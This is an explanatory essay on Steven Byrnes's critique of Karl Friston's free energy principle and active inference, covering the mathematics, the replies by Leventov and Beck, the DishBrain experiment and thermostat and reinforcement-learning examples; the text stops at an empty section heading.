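# Steven Byrnes's critique of the free energy principle

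## The free energy principle and what Byrnes objects to

The free energy principle (FEP) is a mathematical claim about anything that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings, such as a bacterium, a brain or a whole animal. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, developed it over the 2000s. He holds that every such system can be described as minimising one statistical quantity, variational free energy, which measures roughly how badly a set of beliefs accounts for incoming data. Active inference, a theory of perception and behaviour, has developed around the principle. In *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces*, Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) list active inference simulations of reading, eye movements, hallucinations, addictive choice and the video game Doom. Some supporters also see active inference as a way to build artificial agents, and so as a rival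 to reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring more numerical reward.

Steven Byrnes thinks people who want to understand brains can safely ignore the free energy principle. He has a physics PhD from UC Berkeley, according to the Foresight Institute's profile, *Steven Byrnes*, and now works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), with what he calls "a particular focus on brain algorithms". He is concerned with brain-like AGI, which would use learning algorithms similar to those of the human brain. Predicting what such an AGI will want requires a clear account of how those algorithms produce wants.

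Byrnes published *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much informal AI safety research. The post is dated 2 March 2023 on LessWrong's *Free Energy Principle* page. Less than eighteen hours later, Roman Leventov, who had been writing about active inference on the forum since the previous summer, posted *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*. Leventov conceded that some of the arguments were valid but thought none strong enough to justify dropping the principle. Jeff Beck defended the principle in the comments on other grounds, as an attempt to define an agent mathematically.

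Byrnes has revised the post several times. In May 2023 he added a note on what he had read, mainly five books (by Andy Clark, Jakob Hohwy, Mark Solms, Lisa Feldman Barrett and Anil Seth) and a number of papers, some by Friston. His remarks about what "the literature" neglects are therefore probably most reliable for popular and philosophical works. In December 2024 he added section 8, on the difference between wanting something and expecting it.

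The June 2026 revision clarified two passages. The first concerns a lizard that seeks out warm and cool spots. In 2023, Byrnes asked readers to suppose that an RL algorithm in its brain produced this behavior, and Leventov first took this to mean a real lizard whose algorithm scientists would still have to discover. In the current text, the lizard runs PPO, a standard RL algorithm, exactly as a textbook describes it. The second passage defines "explicit prediction", which in 2023 meant a signal "optimized to approximate a different signal that will occur in the future". Read literally, that definition includes a system that makes its forecasts come true by tampering with the outcome. The current text excludes such systems by requiring that the match come from correcting the model whenever the two signals disagree.

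### Surprise and free energy

The mathematics starts from a generative model, which is a probability model of how hidden causes in the world produce observations. Take a room that is warm with probability 0.8. A thermometer in it reads "high" with probability 0.9 if the room is warm and 0.2 if it is cold. Multiplying these out gives the probability of every combination of room and reading, and that is the whole generative model:

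| | reads "high" | reads "low" |
|---|---|---|
| room is warm | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| room is cold | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The thermometer reads "low". The model gave that reading a total probability of 0.08 + 0.16 = 0.24. Surprise, in the technical sense, is the negative logarithm of this probability, here −ln 0.24 = 1.43. An agent can be in a high-surprise state without feeling surprised.

With two possible rooms, anyone can add up the column. A realistic model has so many hidden causes that the sum becomes impossible to compute, and this is where variational free energy comes in:

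$$F = \sum_s q(s)\,\ln\frac{q(s)}{p(s,o)}$$

Here *s* runs over the hidden states (warm, cold), *o* is the observation, *p(s,o)* is the entry in the table, and *q(s)* is the agent's current belief about the room. The formula uses individual table entries but not the column total.

Suppose the agent sees "low" but doesn't update its belief, so *q* stays at 0.8 for warm. Then F = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.08) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.16) = 1.89. If the agent instead follows Bayes' rule, its probability of a warm room given a low reading is 0.08/0.24, or one third, and F is 1.43, which equals the surprise.

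The match is no accident. Since *p(s,o)* equals *p(s|o)p(o)*, one can rearrange the formula as

$$F = D_{KL}[\,q(s)\,\|\,p(s|o)\,] - \ln p(o)$$

The last term is the surprise. The term before it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree, so free energy is never lower than surprise, and it equals surprise when beliefs are exactly Bayesian. The stubborn agent's extra 0.46 came from holding the wrong belief. An agent that adjusts *q* to reduce F is doing approximate Bayesian inference, whether or not it could have done exact inference. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers used this method well before Friston applied it to brains.

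None of this shows that organisms minimise free energy in particular. Adding any non-negative function to surprise also gives an upper bound on it, as Mann, Pain and Kirchhoff (2022) point out in *Free energy*, a guide for philosophers that aims neither to defend nor to attack the framework. They add that the appeal to intractable sums assumes organisms have the kind of model that makes the sums intractable, and they find no clear justification for that assumption in the literature.

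While the thermometer reads "low", the agent can reduce free energy to 1.43 at best by improving its beliefs. But it can also turn on a heater. Once the thermometer reads "high", an observation with total probability 0.76, surprise is −ln 0.76 = 0.27, and free energy also falls to 0.27 if the agent raises its belief that the room is warm to about 95%. The agent can therefore lower free energy by changing its beliefs or by changing the world. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2024), in *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior*, count the treatment of perception and action under one objective among the theory's key innovations. They also trace the theory partly to mid-century cybernetics and its interest in feedback control, which means measuring a quantity and acting to push it back towards a set point.

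In the heater example, heating the room lowers surprise only because the model already rated a warm room as likely. If the prior instead gave a cold room a probability of 0.8, the same arithmetic would lead the agent to open a window. The agent uses the prior as a forecast when it interprets the thermometer and as a goal when it reaches for the heater. Da Costa and colleagues describe this as an "optimism bias" that agents may build into their models, so that they score preferred sensations as more probable. Mann and colleagues call this double use controversial and say it needs justification. Byrnes's later complaint about wanting and expecting is directed at it.

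### Planning with expected free energy

Variational free energy scores beliefs against data that have already arrived. A plan has to answer to data that have not. Active inference, a theory of how agents perceive and act, therefore adds a further quantity, expected free energy, which scores each candidate plan π:

$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{KL}[\,q(o|\pi)\,\|\,p(o)\,]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(s|\pi)}\big[H[p(o|s)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

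Risk is how far the outcomes the agent predicts under the plan diverge from the outcomes it prefers. The distribution *p(o)*, called the prior preference, takes the place of goals. Ambiguity is the expected uncertainty (the entropy, *H*) of observations given the hidden states the plan would lead to. A plan gets a low score if it leads to preferred outcomes and to situations where observations reveal what is going on. Da Costa and colleagues give the example of switching on a light in the dark. The lower a plan's score, the more likely the agent is to choose it.

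Preferences can also be over hidden states, as in a small example from Mann and colleagues. A cat spends 60% of its time in the kitchen and 40% in the bedroom, and the owner's preferences have the same proportions. If the owner puts the cat in the kitchen, it stays there with probability 0.9. If the owner puts it in the bedroom, it wanders and is equally likely to be in either room. From their figures, risk is 0.23 for the kitchen and 0.02 for the bedroom, while ambiguity hardly differs (0.63 against 0.60). The bedroom has the lower total (0.62 against 0.86), so the owner puts the cat there.

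This result is odd by the standards of ordinary decision theory. The kitchen is the more "preferred" room, and an owner who wanted the cat there as often as possible would put it there. But an active inference agent tries to match a distribution, and an even split is closer to 60/40 than 90/10 is. Matching makes fairly good sense for something like body temperature, where health involves some fluctuation around a typical value. It is less obvious that matching makes sense for goals in general.

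### The principle and the theory

The formulas so far describe an agent that happens to minimise free energy, but the FEP makes a much broader claim. To state it, Friston and his colleagues separate a system from everything else with a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once their values are known, make the system's inside statistically independent of its outside. For a bacterium, Da Costa and colleagues suggest the cell membrane as the sensory part of the blanket and the actin filaments of the cytoskeleton as the active part. They also assume that the system persists, returning to a characteristic range of states after disturbances. Given both assumptions, they say, one can describe the system's internal states as beliefs about the outside and changes in those states as minimising variational free energy.

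A simulation by Mann and colleagues shows why the phrase "one can cast" matters. The simulated creature dies if its surface temperature reaches 4 or −4. A sensible version warms itself when its temperature is at or below zero and cools itself otherwise, and its free energy stays around 2. A version that acts on coin flips reaches 4 after 80 steps and dies. Its free energy at that moment is infinite, because the model gives fatal temperatures a probability of zero. The survivor minimises free energy, as the principle requires, but it is hard to find a belief about the world inside it. In the creature's model, temperature carries no information about whether the surroundings are warming or cooling it, so the belief *q* that minimises free energy is an even split at every temperature. The creature's inner state does not match that belief, because it switches between two settings as the temperature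 crosses zero.

Active inference, taken as an account of brains, is a different kind of claim, and it could be false. For instance, Da Costa and colleagues match terms in their equations to the average membrane potentials and firing rates of groups of neurons, and recordings could contradict that match. Mann and colleagues cite an earlier proposal by Friston and Klaas Stephan that the brain uses a particular simplification, the mean-field approximation, to minimise free energy. That proposal would be wrong if the brain had no structures corresponding to the parts of that calculation.

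Even defenders of the principle disagree about where it stops and the testable theory begins. Da Costa and colleagues reserve the name "process theory" for hypotheses about neural machinery. They treat the selection of plans by expected free energy as part of the principle, because they think it follows from basic assumptions about living systems. Leventov, in his reply to Byrnes, argues instead that the FEP covers only a system's beliefs about its present surroundings, so beliefs about the future, and the choice of actions in light of them, are extra assumptions. On this view active inference is "merely inspired by" the principle, and he agrees that much of the literature obscures this gap.

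If the choice of plans follows from the principle, then Byrnes's charge that the principle is true by definition also applies to much of active inference. If Leventov is right, the charge doesn't apply to active inference, but the mathematics no longer supports it either, and its proponents have to show how it compares with RL and other rivals, as they would for any other theory.

### What Byrnes accepts

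Byrnes agrees with more of this research programme than the title of his post suggests. He thinks the human cortex, together with the thalamus, has a generative model that makes explicit predictions about upcoming sensory inputs and updates when those predictions are wrong. Someone who watches a ball fall expects it to bounce, and if it doesn't, they will expect no bounce next time. Machine-learning researchers call this self-supervised learning, in which a system learns to predict data from other data and uses what happens as the correct answer. Byrnes regards the idea as uncontroversial in neuroscience, and notes that it is endorsed by people far from Friston's circle, including Jeff Hawkins, Randall O'Reilly and Yann LeCun.

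He also accepts that the cortex interprets its inputs by finding a generative model that fits them, in a way at least loosely like Bayesian inference. In the neon colour spreading illusion, for example, people see a blue-tinted disc on a uniformly white background. He includes a person's own actions in the model. Someone about to stand up predicts that their head will move, their chair will shift and their muscles will carry out the plan. Byrnes doesn't object if a researcher proposes that the cortex and thalamus do approximate Bayesian inference, and the calculations include a term labelled "variational free energy", because that is a claim that could turn out to be wrong.

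In *A preposterous principle?*, Jakob Hohwy, a philosopher sympathetic to Friston, describes a position much like this one as a way to "curtail" the principle. On this view, evolution may well have given the brain a mechanism for testing hypotheses, alongside many others that do other jobs.

Byrnes rejects the unrestricted version of the principle, a grand unified theory of the whole brain that extends even to the circuit deep in the brainstem that regulates heart rate. Some researchers hold this view. According to Mann and colleagues, Friston was arguing in 2003 that the visual cortex minimises free energy, by 2006 that almost everything the brain does amounts to this, and by 2012 that almost everything any biological system does amounts to it. Pezzulo and colleagues apply the theory to the sort of circuit Byrnes has in mind. They suggest that the brain may control the body's internal state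 by issuing predictions about it, which serve as set points, and that autonomic reflexes then fulfil those predictions. They describe movement in the same way, with predictions about the position of the limbs in place of motor commands.

Byrnes would rather describe each brain mechanism specifically, calling a brainstem circuit a feedback controller if it is one, and doing the same for parts of the brain that run RL or self-supervised learning. In the comments, he compared looking for a single account of all these mechanisms to looking for a grand unified theory of the body that covers both the shoulder's ball-and-socket joint and the kidney's filtering of blood.

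Byrnes holds that the principle is true by definition and so adds nothing to the study of the brain, and that its vocabulary blurs differences between mechanisms that matter for predicting what a brain-like AGI would want. Leventov and Beck, along with Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, defend the principle as a general language for physical systems. Leventov considers such a language useful because nobody knows what architecture the first AGI will have. He also offers a narrower defence, in which the principle matters less and the only question is whether active inference predicts the behaviour of animals and machines better than its competitors do.

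## Can a principle that is true by definition explain the brain?

Byrnes begins by saying that the FEP is true by definition, which many of Friston's allies accept. In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* he links to statements saying so by Friston and by Beren Millidge, who has published on the principle. Byrnes doesn't count this as a fault in itself, since every proved theorem, including Fermat's Last Theorem, is a tautology in the same sense. Other critics are harsher. The preprint *The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory*, for instance, calls the principle "fundamentally unscientific" on the grounds that it is unfalsifiable.

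Byrnes argues that because the FEP is a tautology, people studying the brain don't have to use it. Whatever follows from the FEP also follows directly from its premises, which he summarises as homeostasis (keeping internal conditions such as temperature steady) and bodily integrity. The only question is whether mentioning the FEP helps.

### Noether's theorem and trivia

To decide whether a tautology helps, Byrnes compares Noether's theorem with a pointless bit of mathematical trivia. Noether's theorem shows that each continuous symmetry in the laws of physics has a corresponding conserved quantity. For example, a molecule drifting through empty space keeps its angular momentum because the laws are the same in every direction. A physicist could prove this from first principles without the theorem, but would end up writing something very close to the theorem's own proof. People who try to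 avoid Noether's theorem keep having to rederive it, which doesn't happen with the trivia, even though it is equally true.

Byrnes considers the FEP trivial. He says that every concrete claim he has seen about the brain's algorithms was easier to discuss without it. He thinks the idea that the cortex predicts its inputs and learns from its errors is important, but people had it long before Friston and can understand it without his work. This judgment rests partly on Byrnes's own experience, as he acknowledges with the phrase "from my perspective". Someone trained on Friston's papers might find that free energy comes up all the time. A good example of the FEP making such a claim easier to discuss would be a stronger reply to Byrnes than more argument about tautologies.

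Byrnes also tests claims that the FEP makes organisms do X by looking for the simplest imaginable thing that has homeostasis and bodily integrity but doesn't do X. For example, to test the claim that an agent must learn a model of its environment in order to minimise free energy, he imagines a very simple organism that evolved in a perfectly uniform environment. It has no use for learning about its surroundings, so it never evolves the machinery to do so. The organism survives, so the FEP applies to it, and therefore the FEP cannot imply learning. One could still say that learning is often useful to organisms, but everyone already knew that.

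A defender in the comments replied that in the FEP's sense even rocks "learn", because a rock's temperature is an inference about the temperature outside. In their paper on the map-territory fallacy, Ramstead and colleagues describe a reading of the principle much like this one, in which anything coupled to something else models it in a "very trivial sense", because the state of one carries an estimate of the other's statistics. This keeps the implication true by weakening the meaning of "learn". A neuroscientist who asks whether some brain region learns wants to know whether it gets better at something, which a rock warming in the sun does not.

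### Bacteria, stars and Hamiltonians

Byrnes's second argument is that the FEP applies equally well to bacteria and human brains. He lists questions he would like answered, such as how curiosity works, or what the retrosplenial cortex signals to the superior colliculus. Bacteria have at best a distant analogue of curiosity, and no cortex. He finds it odd to expect a principle that covers both bacteria and brains to be a helpful first step toward answering these questions.

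Commenters objected that the laws of physics also apply to both. Byrnes conceded that his line had been "a bit of cheap shot" and offered a better version that doesn't depend on bacteria. Given the initial conditions, the laws of physics determine what happens next, whereas homeostasis rules out very little, since a creature that has it may explore its surroundings or ignore them. Many universal principles are informative, but Byrnes objects that the free energy principle hardly constrains anything.

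Another commenter applied the whole critique to Hamiltonian mechanics, a formulation of classical physics that describes a system by its positions, its momenta and a function giving its energy. It is close to tautological, it covers both atoms and stars, and beginners find it less natural than thinking about particles in space, so the commenter asked whether physicists should drop it. Byrnes answered that a physicist who tried to avoid Hamiltonian mechanics would run into almost every part of it within a few practical problems, such as doing quantum mechanics or working out which quantities a system conserves. He also thought physicists use it more carefully than proponents use the FEP. Nobody says that stars burn hydrogen as a consequence of Hamiltonian mechanics, because that is a specific fact about stars that could have been otherwise. He thinks people make this mistake when they claim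 that organisms model their environments as a consequence of the FEP.

### How a principle can lead to predictions

Leventov's answer to the tautology charge relies on Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2022), in *On Bayesian Mechanics*, who also put the FEP beside Noether's theorem. They separate a principle from the equations of motion it yields and from the behaviour of a particular system. Their main example is the principle of stationary action. For a particle of mass *m* at position *q*, in a potential *V*, the action is

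$$S = \int \left(\tfrac{1}{2}m\dot q^2 - V(q)\right)dt$$

The particle follows a path for which small changes leave *S* unchanged to first order. Working out that condition gives Newton's second law:

$$m\ddot q = -\frac{\partial V}{\partial q}$$

No experiment can refute the principle on its own, because it does not specify the potential *V*. But given the Earth's gravitational potential and a starting velocity, it predicts where a ball will land.

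The FEP leaves the choice of generative model to the researcher. Once the researcher specifies one, reducing free energy step by step gives equations for how beliefs change, which can be matched to neural activity and tested. An untestable principle can therefore contribute to testable science. But a failed test would count only against the generative model or the way it was matched to neurons, and the FEP supplies neither. A neuroscientist can get the same equations by assuming that the cortex performs approximate Bayesian inference, without accepting any claim about everything that persists. Byrnes already considers that assumption a respectable hypothesis.

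Friston first offered the FEP as a theory of the brain, but Ramstead and colleagues now class it as a mathematical structure with no empirical content of its own. Colombo and Wright (2018), in *First principles in the life sciences*, note that people have called it a postulate, an unfalsifiable principle, a natural law and an imperative. Having so many descriptions of the FEP makes it hard to criticise and hard to know when it has succeeded.

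### Beck's defence by definition

Jeff Beck agrees that the principle is a tautology but thinks this criticism misses the purpose of the programme, which is to define an agent, or any "thing", in terms that fit known physics. Definitions, he argues, are supposed to be tautologies. He draws a comparison with set theory, where mathematicians before the twentieth century took it as obvious that any property defines a set. Bertrand Russell then showed that this assumption leads to a contradiction, because the set of all sets that don't contain themselves would contain itself if and only if it didn't. According to Beck, mathematicians found the flaw only because they tried to formalise the idea. Talk of matter having "beliefs" might hide a similar contradiction, and nobody will know until someone writes down exactly what it means.

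Beck thinks reinforcement learning defines agents badly. It starts from a given set of senses and actions, which leaves open whether a person's brain ends at the base of the skull, at the fingertips or at the things arranged on the desk. It also explains behaviour by combining beliefs with a reward function, so when a prediction fails, an observer can't tell which of the two was wrong without further assumptions. The free energy principle instead defines an agent by its Markov blanket and the statistics of that blanket. Beck admits that this "doesn't quite work for very technical reasons" but thinks it is the right kind of definition.

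Byrnes replied that definitions and algorithms are different topics. If he understands a robot's algorithm well enough to say what the robot will do and why, he doesn't feel he is missing anything important without a rigorous account of what it "believes". In his view, such an account wouldn't reveal how the brain works either. The desk example persuades him that the boundary of an agent is arbitrary and that there is nothing to define. He said he would change his mind if someone used the FEP to build a definition that counts him as an agent but not a rock or a flame, and that nobody can restate without the FEP. He would regard that as the first good reason to talk about the principle.

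In their Bayesian mechanics paper, Ramstead and colleagues don't expect the FEP to meet that condition by itself. They write that the principle covers stones as well as people, and that conclusive statements about what separates living from non-living systems "should be regarded as impossible" within their framework. Beck could still build a definition of agency on the principle by adding conditions that stones fail, but those conditions, rather than the FEP, would then distinguish agents from stones. His analogy with Russell still holds, since formalising a vague idea is a good way to find out whether it is coherent, but it supports the FEP more as philosophy of mind than as neuroscience. Beck more or less says so when he calls the programme "physics inspired philosophy of mind".

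### Is the principle a theorem?

Both sides have so far assumed that someone has proved the FEP. One commenter on Byrnes's post had searched the primary sources for a precise statement and proof, like those textbooks give for Noether's theorem, and hadn't found them. Lancelot Da Costa formed a similar impression while working with Friston as a master's student. In his doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), he recalls realising that the principle was "a physicist's intuition" that still lacked rigorous underpinnings, although Friston had made considerable progress towards them.

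Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found that different papers had defined the Markov blanket in non-equivalent ways. They also gave a counterexample to the original "free energy lemma", the step used to redescribe a system's internal dynamics as inference about the outside. They left open whether a corrected version might work.

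Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, replied that some of these observations were correct but "none confound the FEP". Biehl and his co-authors had pointed out that a system's inside and outside can have no direct influence on each other without being statistically independent given the boundary, and vice versa. Friston and his co-authors agreed, and said that the FEP applies only where both conditions hold, which narrows the principle. They added that much of the critique was "completely understandable" because the early papers had not made this explicit.

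One of the two conditions can hold without the other because an animal's actions change the world, and the animal then senses those changes. Over time, this loop can leave inside and outside correlated in ways that the boundary's present state doesn't account for. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues checked how often the principle's requirements hold in weakly coupled linear systems with random noise, which are about the simplest systems that could satisfy them. They found that the requirements hold only for a very narrow range of parameters. The systems that meet them need a symmetry between perception and action that would be highly unusual in a living thing.

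They also found a problem in cases where the principle does apply. The derivation treats the rate at which a system's average state changes as if it were the average rate of change given the current state of the boundary, which ignores how the system got there. They compare this to saying that a population's behaviour maximises reproductive fitness on average. That might be true but give little idea of what one animal will do next, which depends on its own history. In their linear systems, free energy gradients were uninformative about particular trajectories.

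Defenders dispute how much of this criticism is valid. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) say the critique improved the field's understanding of the principle and accept that it found a real ambiguity in the equations, but argue that it gets the relation between surprise and free energy wrong. Leventov points out that a newer formulation based on paths through time doesn't need the system to settle into a steady state, so judging the principle by work from before 2022 may be unfair. Others cite a later result that Markov blankets become almost certain to exist as the number of variables grows.

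If that last result holds for real organisms, it answers the worry about rarity, but a boundary that almost every large system has doesn't single out organisms or agents. Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues raised a related doubt in "The Emperor's New Markov Blankets". The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets for Bayesian networks, which are graphs of how variables depend on one another. In these graphs, a Markov blanket shows which variables one can ignore once others are known. Friston's school often treats the blankets as real boundaries around real creatures, and Bruineberg's group argued that the mathematics doesn't justify this step without extra philosophical assumptions. In "Making life & mind as clear as possible, but not clearer", a commentary on that article, Gomez-Marin warned that in "seeking to understand everything in principle, we may explain nothing in practice".

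So Byrnes may have conceded too much to the principle. If the proof needs the stricter conditions, the FEP isn't true of organisms by definition, and someone would have to check whether a given brain or bacterium satisfies them. If the conditions are loose enough to cover everything, the principle has little content. Ramstead and colleagues describe Bayesian mechanics, the toolkit built on the FEP, as formalising the truism that on average "systems will do what it is that they do on average". In either case, we can't infer from an organism's staying alive that it has a particular kind of brain.

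The philosopher Daniel Williams gives the most useful explanation of why people think otherwise. He distinguishes a descriptive reading of the FEP, on which one *can* redescribe any self-organising system as minimising free energy, from an explanatory reading, on which systems persist *by* minimising it. The descriptive reading is plausibly true of everything that persists, but it has no important implications for how brains work. The explanatory reading would have such implications, but the argument from existence doesn't support it. Williams argues that much of the principle's appeal comes from switching between the two readings.

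Friston's own recent statement is closest to the descriptive reading. In *The Physics of ‘As If’*, a response to a 2025 book by Michael Kirchhoff, he writes that the brain looks "as if" it were making sense of its inputs under a generative model, and that this "as if" expresses a mathematical equivalence open to several interpretations. He compares this to how an astronomer can describe the Moon's motion exactly by treating it as a sphere with only a position and a velocity, though anyone planning to land there needs to know about the craters. He says that inference can likewise be an exact description of neural activity at a suitable scale.

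The comparison fairly explains what a coarse description is for, but describing the Moon as a sphere is useful because it predicts the orbit. Friston derives predictive coding, a specific theory of how the cortex works, by adding three simplifying approximations to the general equations. Researchers can test predictive coding, but a failed test would count against the approximations, not the principle.

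### Neurons that play Pong

Byrnes asked for a claim about the brain that is easier to see with the FEP than without it. In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, Leventov offers the DishBrain experiment as an example, which Brett Kagan and colleagues published in *Neuron* in 2022. They grew human or rodent neurons on an array of electrodes and connected the culture to a simplified version of the video game Pong. The electrodes fed in information about the game, and the culture's activity moved the paddle. The culture received regular stimulation at 75 millivolts and 100 hertz after a hit, and random stimulation at 150 millivolts and 5 hertz after a miss. If neurons act to make their inputs more predictable, they should learn to hit the ball. Kagan's team reported apparent learning within five minutes, which didn't appear in control conditions, and said that further experiments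 showed the importance of structured feedback.

Leventov regards active inference as inspired by the FEP rather than derived from it, but he also wondered whether DishBrain might be evidence that the FEP does lead to active inference, at least in neural tissue.

The DishBrain effect looks small. In the comments on *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, one reader found from the published figures that the average rally was about one hit long, and only slightly longer in minutes 6 to 20 than in the first five. The paddle seemed to fill nearly half the screen, so the reader expected a culture that had learned nothing to score about one. Leventov answered that he had only skimmed the DishBrain paper and deferred to its results. He said he had offered DishBrain as a case where active inference is the natural first explanation, not as evidence that the theory is true. He argued that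 a uniform culture has no brain regions or pathways that could explain its behavior, and that simulating every connection has failed even for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons.

That is a reasonable point about levels of description, but Leventov also grants that at this scale one form of RL would be indistinguishable from active inference. If so, DishBrain can't show that active inference explains the culture better than RL does.

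Byrnes believes that selective analysis made the neuron cultures appear to learn. He linked to a published criticism of the study, but agreed when someone pointed out that it concerned words such as "sentience" and didn't reanalyse the data. His other objections would apply even if a clean replication found the same result. The stimulation after a hit differed from the stimulation after a miss in voltage and frequency as well as predictability, and he guesses that neurons respond to the waveform. An experimenter could test this by matching the two signals on everything except predictability. Even if predictability mattered, Byrnes would still doubt that the result extended to the brain's thousands of neuron types. He sees the cortex as an intricate machine for running a learning algorithm, and a culture as a heap of that machine's parts.

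He also suspects that proponents change the meaning of "surprise." The experiment is based on the idea that neurons avoid unpredictable input, yet people seek out magic tricks and puzzling toys. When critics raise such cases, proponents explain that "surprise" means something more complicated than failing to predict what comes next. Byrnes replies that, in that case, an experiment on literal unpredictability doesn't support the theory.

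An experiment that Takuya Isomura, Friston and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2023 comes closer to meeting his challenge, because it tested quantitative predictions about neurons that could have failed. They stimulated cultured rat cortical neurons with mixtures of signals from two hidden sources, and neurons came to respond selectively to one source or the other. The team had worked out which generative model such a network would correspond to, and found that connection strengths changed in the direction that lowers free energy under that model. Drugs that raised or lowered the network's excitability disrupted the inference in the way that altered prior beliefs would.

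The predictions also concern only inference, since the cultures could not act on their environment and had no goals. Byrnes does not dispute the proposal that cortical tissue does something like Bayesian inference. Isomura's team acknowledged that applying the FEP to real neurons means committing to a particular process theory, and the experiment tested that theory's specific claims about synapses and firing rather than the FEP itself.

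## Is active inference a useful way to describe control and reward learning?

Byrnes also doubts that active inference is a good way to describe particular systems, even very simple ones. His first example is a thermostat. As a room cools, a metal coil bends until it closes a switch and turns on a heater. When the room warms up, the coil bends back and the heater goes off. An engineer would call this feedback control. In active inference terms, the thermostat and heater "predict" that the room will keep a constant temperature, and the heater makes the prediction come true.

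### Four questions about a thermostat

In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes asks what happens if a thermostat's switch is a bit sticky, if two thermostats control one heater through an AND gate or an OR gate, or if the heater can turn on only once an hour. He bets that people who think in terms of feedback will find these questions easy and leaves the answers to the reader.

A sticky switch turns the heater on late and off late, so the temperature swings more widely and the heater cycles less often. If one thermostat is set to 18 °C and the other to 21 °C, an AND gate runs the heater only when both call for heat, so the room settles near 18 °C. An OR gate runs it when either calls for heat, so the room settles near 21 °C. If the heater can start only once an hour, the room cools after each burst of heating until the hour is up, and on a cold day it may spend most of its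 time below the set point.

It is much harder to get these answers from "predictions". The two thermostats "predict" 18 and 21, and only the wiring determines which comes true. The modeller has to work that out before writing down that the AND pair "predicts" 18. The once-an-hour heater is harder still. An agent that chose plans by expected free energy, with a model that included the limit, would heat the room past the set point to store up warmth, whereas a mechanical thermostat just switches off. To describe the thermostat correctly, the modeller must leave the limit out of its generative model, and would know to do this only because they already understand thermostats.

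Byrnes also cites his own experience designing a complicated controller with several interacting loops, which worked in simulation as he had imagined. He adds that none of the engineers he has worked with ever mentioned active inference. This is weaker evidence than the quiz, since engineers may not have heard of the theory.

### What active inference adds to a controller

Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models*, worked out the active inference description for a smoother kind of controller. PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control and its simpler variant without the derivative term account for more than 90% of industrial controllers, by their figures. The controller computes its output from the error *e*, the gap between the target and the measurement:

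$$u(t) = k_p\,e(t) + k_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + k_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

The proportional term pushes harder when the gap is bigger. The integral term builds up if the gap persists, as when a car drives into a steady headwind, and the derivative term damps fluctuations. Engineers have to choose the three gains, *k*, which is often difficult.

Baltieri and Buckley start from a generative model in which a car's speed quickly settles at the target, and they weight this assumption far more heavily than the speedometer. Minimising free energy then pins the controller's estimate of its speed to the target, whatever the speedometer reads. The only way left to reduce free energy is to act. If the controller also assumes that its actions raise the readings one for one, its action *a* changes at the rate

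$$\dot a \approx \pi_z(\eta-\psi) + \pi_{z'}(\eta'-\psi') + \pi_{z''}(\eta''-\psi'')$$

Here ψ is the measured speed, η is the target, and primes mark rates of change. Each π is a precision, the assumed reliability of one kind of reading. Differentiating the PID formula gives an equation of the same form, with the three gains in place of the three precisions.

This leads to a rule for tuning the gains to reduce free energy. The researchers simulated 20 cars hit by a sudden disturbance, and the cars strayed less from their target speed with tuning than without it. The tuned controllers were also more sensitive to measurement noise, and the researchers had to stop the tuning before the disturbance arrived. They compared the tuned cars only with the same cars on their starting gains, so the experiment doesn't show that the rule beats the ones engineers already use. But *Predictive Coding* (2021),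 a review, suggests that the equivalence could reveal PID's hidden assumptions and help engineers add what they know about the system. The equivalence doesn't help with switches and logic gates.

In the comments on Byrnes's post, Leventov agreed that calling a thermostat an active inference agent is unhelpful, but denied that it is incorrect. He compared it to calling a group a semigroup. A semigroup is a set with an associative operation, and a group is a semigroup that also has an identity element and an inverse for every element. In his view, every simple feedback controller is an active inference agent, just as every group is a semigroup. He added that the thermostat "predicts" a distribution of temperatures rather than a constant temperature.

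The analogy also shows what the general label leaves out. Someone who knows only that the integers form a semigroup under addition doesn't know that integers can be subtracted. Leventov's own account also seems to exclude the thermostat, because it requires an active inference agent to have beliefs about the future and select actions by expected free energy. Baltieri and Buckley's controller never compares plans, and it reduces only variational free energy, using current readings. If the looser definition is right, it is hard to see what it excludes. Byrnes asked for an example of something with homeostasis that isn't an active inference agent, and said he would have guessed a thermostat.

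### The lizard that runs PPO

Byrnes makes the same argument about reinforcement learning, using his example of a lizard whose brain runs PPO (proximal policy optimisation). In the current text, the lizard's reward is the negative squared difference between its internal temperature and a set point. PPO tries out actions, estimates which did better than expected and makes those more likely, while limiting how much the policy changes in one update. One could instead describe the lizard as "predicting" a constant body temperature and acting to make that true.

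Leventov at first thought the lizard was a real one. In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, he objected that imposing RL on it was no more justified than imposing active inference. Byrnes answered that he wasn't imposing anything. He asked Leventov to imagine looking inside the brain and finding every step of PPO in the neurons, including a group of cells wired to compute the divergence between the old policy and the new one. Leventov said he had mentally skipped the part of the 2023 text that stipulated an RL algorithm. The June 2026 revision makes that stipulation hard to miss.

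Once Leventov accepted the example, he agreed that the PPO description was more precise. But he thought a general vocabulary was still useful for thinking about agency and about whether an agent will accept correction, because "reward" applies to RL agents but, in his view, not to language models.

Leventov's original objection is right about a real lizard, since nobody knows its algorithm in advance. But if we know the imaginary lizard's algorithm, we can work out things that the "prediction" doesn't tell us. Suppose someone swaps the warm and cool rocks, which look alike. Standard PPO has no world model to revise, so the lizard will keep going to the old spot until enough bad outcomes have changed its policy. An agent that planned with a world model might need only one visit to adjust.

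### Does active inference contain RL?

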